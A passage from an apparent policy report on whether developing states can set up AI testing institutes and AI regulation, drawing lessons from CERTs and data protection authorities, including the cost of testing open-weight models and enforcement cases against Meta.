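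AI institutes have no standard design like ITU's for CERTs, so governments also have less to copy. This may be one reason many developing states have an AI strategy but hardly any have an institute.

CERTs also have a stronger profession than AI institutes, with experienced teams training newer ones. Kenya is the only developing state in the international network of AI institutes. Its analysts can learn by taking part in joint tests, but analysts in countries such as Ghana and Bangladesh have to learn some other way. If Bangladesh opened an institute, its staff would have few colleagues abroad to notice bad work or teach them better methods, so the institute would be more likely to copy the form of foreign ones without their capacity.

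### Models that change within months

A CERT's basic skills stay useful for much longer than results about an AI model. Attacks change, but in ten years staff will still need to read a server's records and persuade a bank embarrassed by an attack to talk about it. The Chinese company Moonshot planned to release its Kimi K3 model by 27 July 2026, according to *Kimi K3*, SGLang's guide to running the model with its free software. The model's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, became available for download on 4 November, 100 days after that date.

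Malawi's CERT project took 45 months. If one developer released a model every 100 days, it would release about 14 while an institute that took as long was being set up. The 100-day rate is uncertain because it is based on a single interval, but other developers also release models, which would add to the total.

This makes it easier for an institute to look busy, since it can publish reports on models that people have stopped using. The problem is smaller for an institute that reuses its test requests. The 400 requests that the hypothetical institute wrote to compare English and Kiswahili would work on every new model, and staff would only have to repeat the week of reading. Small institutes should probably spend their first year building such a set of requests, even if they publish fewer reports.

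### Testing without permission

An institute can test an open-weight model without asking the developer. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, so that others can run it, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Lack of access therefore cannot explain why a national institute with enough computing power does not test such models.

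How much such a test shows about the most advanced AI depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka 2026) uses an index that combines many benchmarks to find when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

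The gap grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. It was 64 days when Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, so an institute that needs two months to run its tests would finish with a model about four months behind.

A gap of three months is near the low end of the estimates. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten months where they are private. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because a developer can train a model on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Raschka also points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

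Even ten months would be tolerable for a small institute, since criminals can download the same models and nobody can recall them. But a test of K3.1 Pro does not show how well the safeguards on closed chatbots work.

K3.1 Pro is free to download but costs money to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Its files take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 compressed, according to the Chinese journalist 问舟 (2026) in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. Moonshot built it from K3, which is the same size, so K3's hardware requirements are a reasonable guide to K3.1 Pro's. SGLang lists several ways to run K3, including on eight Nvidia B300 chips, 16 B200 or H200 chips, or 32 of the older H100 chips.

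In July 2026, the cloud company Hyperstack ran Moonshot's K3 model on 32 H100 chips at $64 an hour, and the model was ready eleven minutes after the software started. GMI Cloud, which also rents out chips, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for production. That advice is for services with many users, and an institute does not have many users.

At $64 an hour, renting the chips costs $2,560 for a 40-hour week and about $561,000 for a year of continuous use. Most of the CERTs in Hountomey and colleagues' survey had less than $50,000 a year for equipment and tools. An institute with the same budget could rent the chips for at most 19 weeks a year, if it bought nothing else. It could afford two or three weeks if the staff had their questions ready before the rental began.

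Many tests do not need rented chips. Moonshot also sells access to K3.1 Pro at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. At an average of 500 tokens each, the model's answers to the 800 requests in English and Kiswahili would cost $4. Longer tasks cost more. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives an average of $2.11 per task on its own benchmarks, so 1,000 such tasks would cost about as much as renting the chips for a week.

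The institute needs its own copy of K3, and an engineer to run it, if it wants to run tests that the public interface does not allow or hide its questions from the developer. According to SGLang, nobody has re-measured K3's accuracy on any of the set-ups SGLang lists. If a rented copy made strange mistakes in Kiswahili, somebody would have to work out whether the model or the set-up was at fault. CERTs face the same trade-off with open-source tools.

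This kind of access also depends on companies continuing to publish strong models. In September 2026 Finland and Norway launched an appeal for independent evaluation and testing before release (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*). Pakistan's foreign minister said that month that his government took seriously the calls to slow the most advanced AI, but warned that pacing must not become "a new form of gatekeeping". If governments restricted open-weight models, they might prevent some misuse, but small institutes would lose the strongest models they can test freely and would need a place in whatever body did the testing instead.

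### How data protection laws spread

CERTs and AI safety institutes rarely give orders, so the record of CERTs is a poor guide to what happens when a developing state tries to make a foreign company obey. The record of data protection laws is a better guide, because these laws limit how companies and public bodies collect and use personal information, and most of them create an authority to enforce the limits.

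Sweden passed the first national data privacy law in 1973, and 172 countries had one by March 2025, according to Greenleaf's *172 countries with data privacy laws*. Greenleaf counted 76 countries in 2011 and 132 in 2019, according to MLex's *Once a global rarity, data protection laws 'becoming ubiquitous,' new research shows*. The total grew by an average of seven countries a year between those two counts and has grown by an average of 5.4 a year since 2020. The number of countries depends on how the laws are defined. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted only comprehensive laws in *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*.

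The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the usual template for new data protection laws. Greenleaf told MLex that it was generally the most important influence on them, but that states copied very different parts of it. Ambrock's *Data Protection in Tanzania's Digital Jungle* describes how Tanzania adopted the European principles and is introducing the obligations gradually, whereas many Balkan states took on all the obligations at once. Tanzania's approach is a sensible way to avoid giving institutions duties before they can carry them out. Its High Court regularly refers to European cases, so the copied text has had some effect in practice.

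States have a reason to copy the GDPR that they don't have for setting up CERTs. The EU lets companies send personal data freely to countries whose protection it considers adequate, and it recognised Argentina in 2003. This incentive is closer to competition or coercion than to emulation, because a state without recognition makes it harder for its own companies to receive personal data from the EU.

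Data protection has reached the stage at which states revise their laws. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf concluded for the first time that revisions had become more important than new adoptions. Albania replaced its 2008 law in December 2024 and explicitly aligned the new one with the GDPR, according to the think tank CEPA. This move towards the template is consistent with isomorphic mimicry, but Albania also wants to join the EU and would have to adopt its rules anyway.

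### What the data protection authorities can do

In Africa, 39 of 55 states had a data protection law in 2025 and 34 had an authority, according to a report by the payments company Yellow Card, summarised in Business Today's *African Countries Playing Catch-Up in Data Privacy Protection*. By Ambrock's higher count, only a handful of African states have no law. In Latin America, at least eight states had an authority by 2025: Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Ecuador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay. An authority can lose its independence in practice without any change in the law, but Mexico lost the authority itself in March 2025, when Congress abolished it and a ministry took over its duties.

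Lack of money is a common complaint. Senegal has had a law and an authority since 2008, but when about ten French-speaking African countries met in Dakar in September 2026, a senior Senegalese legislator said the real challenge was getting the authorities adequate resources, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). At least 36 African Union members had expressed interest in technical assistance with data governance.

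Nigeria's authority received 41,000 audit filings and registrations in 2026, compared with 630 in its first year, according to EconoTimes' *NDPC Chief Says Compliance Filings Were Below 5% of Expected Level*. Its head said that 41,000 was less than 5 per cent of what the authority expected, which implies that it expected more than 820,000. He did not explain how the authority reached that figure, so the shortfall is uncertain, but the increase is large. The increase fits the theory that form can come before function better than it fits the theory of mimicry.

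Kenya's record is similar. When the authority first wrote to organisations about the law, some replied by asking who it was, according to its outgoing commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, in allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). After six years, she counted public awareness among the authority's main achievements. She called negotiations with foreign technology companies "lopsided" because Kenya relies on their infrastructure.

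Maximum fines vary widely. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 caps them at five million shillings (about $39,000) or 1 per cent of annual turnover, whichever is lower. Kenya's AI bill also sets its maximum fine at five million shillings. Nigeria's 2023 law allows up to 2 per cent of annual revenue for the most important companies. Authorities also often start with domestic targets. South Africa's authority imposed its first fine, of five million rand, on the country's own justice department in 2023.

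Large states have had some success against foreign companies. In July 2024, after an investigation with the data protection authority, Nigeria's consumer protection commission fined Meta $220 million over its treatment of Nigerian users and their data. A tribunal upheld the fine in 2025.

In the same month, Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' posts and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day. Meta suspended some AI features in Brazil, and the authority lifted the order at the end of August after the company agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier to refuse. A year of fines would have come to about $3.3 million, a negligible sum for Meta. Keeping its more than 100 million Brazilian users was probably a stronger reason to cooperate. Malawi could issue the same order, but Meta has far fewer users there and so would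 have less reason to comply.

### Whether data protection predicts the fate of AI regulation

Data protection is a better precedent for AI regulation than cybersecurity because the task is more similar. In both data protection and AI regulation, a state borrows a European text, makes a new or existing authority responsible for it, and tries to enforce the rules on companies whose engineers and records are mostly abroad. If AI follows the same course, most states will eventually have a law, many authorities will spend their early years making themselves known, and only states with large markets will often get foreign companies to change a product.

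Kenya's data protection authority has issued guidance on AI, and Nigeria's authority plans to regulate it, though its head gave no date. Part of AI regulation will therefore fall to these authorities, and their shortages will directly weaken it.

The precedent is a weaker guide to how fast AI laws will spread. The EU's AI Act does not offer foreign states anything like free movement of data in return for copying it. Governments also disagree openly about whether to regulate. Jahangir and Hendrix report that at the UN in September 2026, Nigeria's vice president said his country refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia", Argentina's president promised not to regulate pre-emptively, and Türkiye's president called for a UN convention. AI bills in Kenya and Chile have also stalled. AI laws may therefore spread more slowly than data protection laws did after 2011.

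Enforcement could be harder too. A person who receives unwanted messages from a company knows whom to report, but a market trader refused credit by an AI system may never learn that a machine was involved, so the authority gets no complaint. Checking what a model can do is also harder than checking what a company has told its users. Experience with data protection is therefore a good guide to how AI rules on notices, consent and records will fare, but it probably makes the prospects for rules on testing look better than they are.

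| Lesson from cybersecurity or data protection | Carries over to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Free software lets a small team start, but skilled staff remain scarce | Institutes | Testing software and open-weight models are free, but somebody has to run them and read the answers |
| Staff learn the work from established teams abroad | Institutes, so far mainly network members | Joint tests teach methods, but Kenya is the only member on the OECD's list |
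| Foreign companies cooperate where they have many users | Regulation | Institutes seldom give orders, while Brazil and Nigeria had markets that Meta wanted to keep |
| Companies start to comply once they know the regulator | Regulation | Filings in Nigeria rose from 630 to 41,000, though most companies still seem not to comply |
| A new body should begin with a few tasks | Both | Four people cannot cover every harm, and Tanzania is phasing in its data rules |
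| Requests from victims show whether a body works | Neither | People often cannot tell that an AI system has harmed them |
| Copying the European text brings easier trade in data | Neither | The EU offers no similar reward for copying its AI Act or founding an institute |
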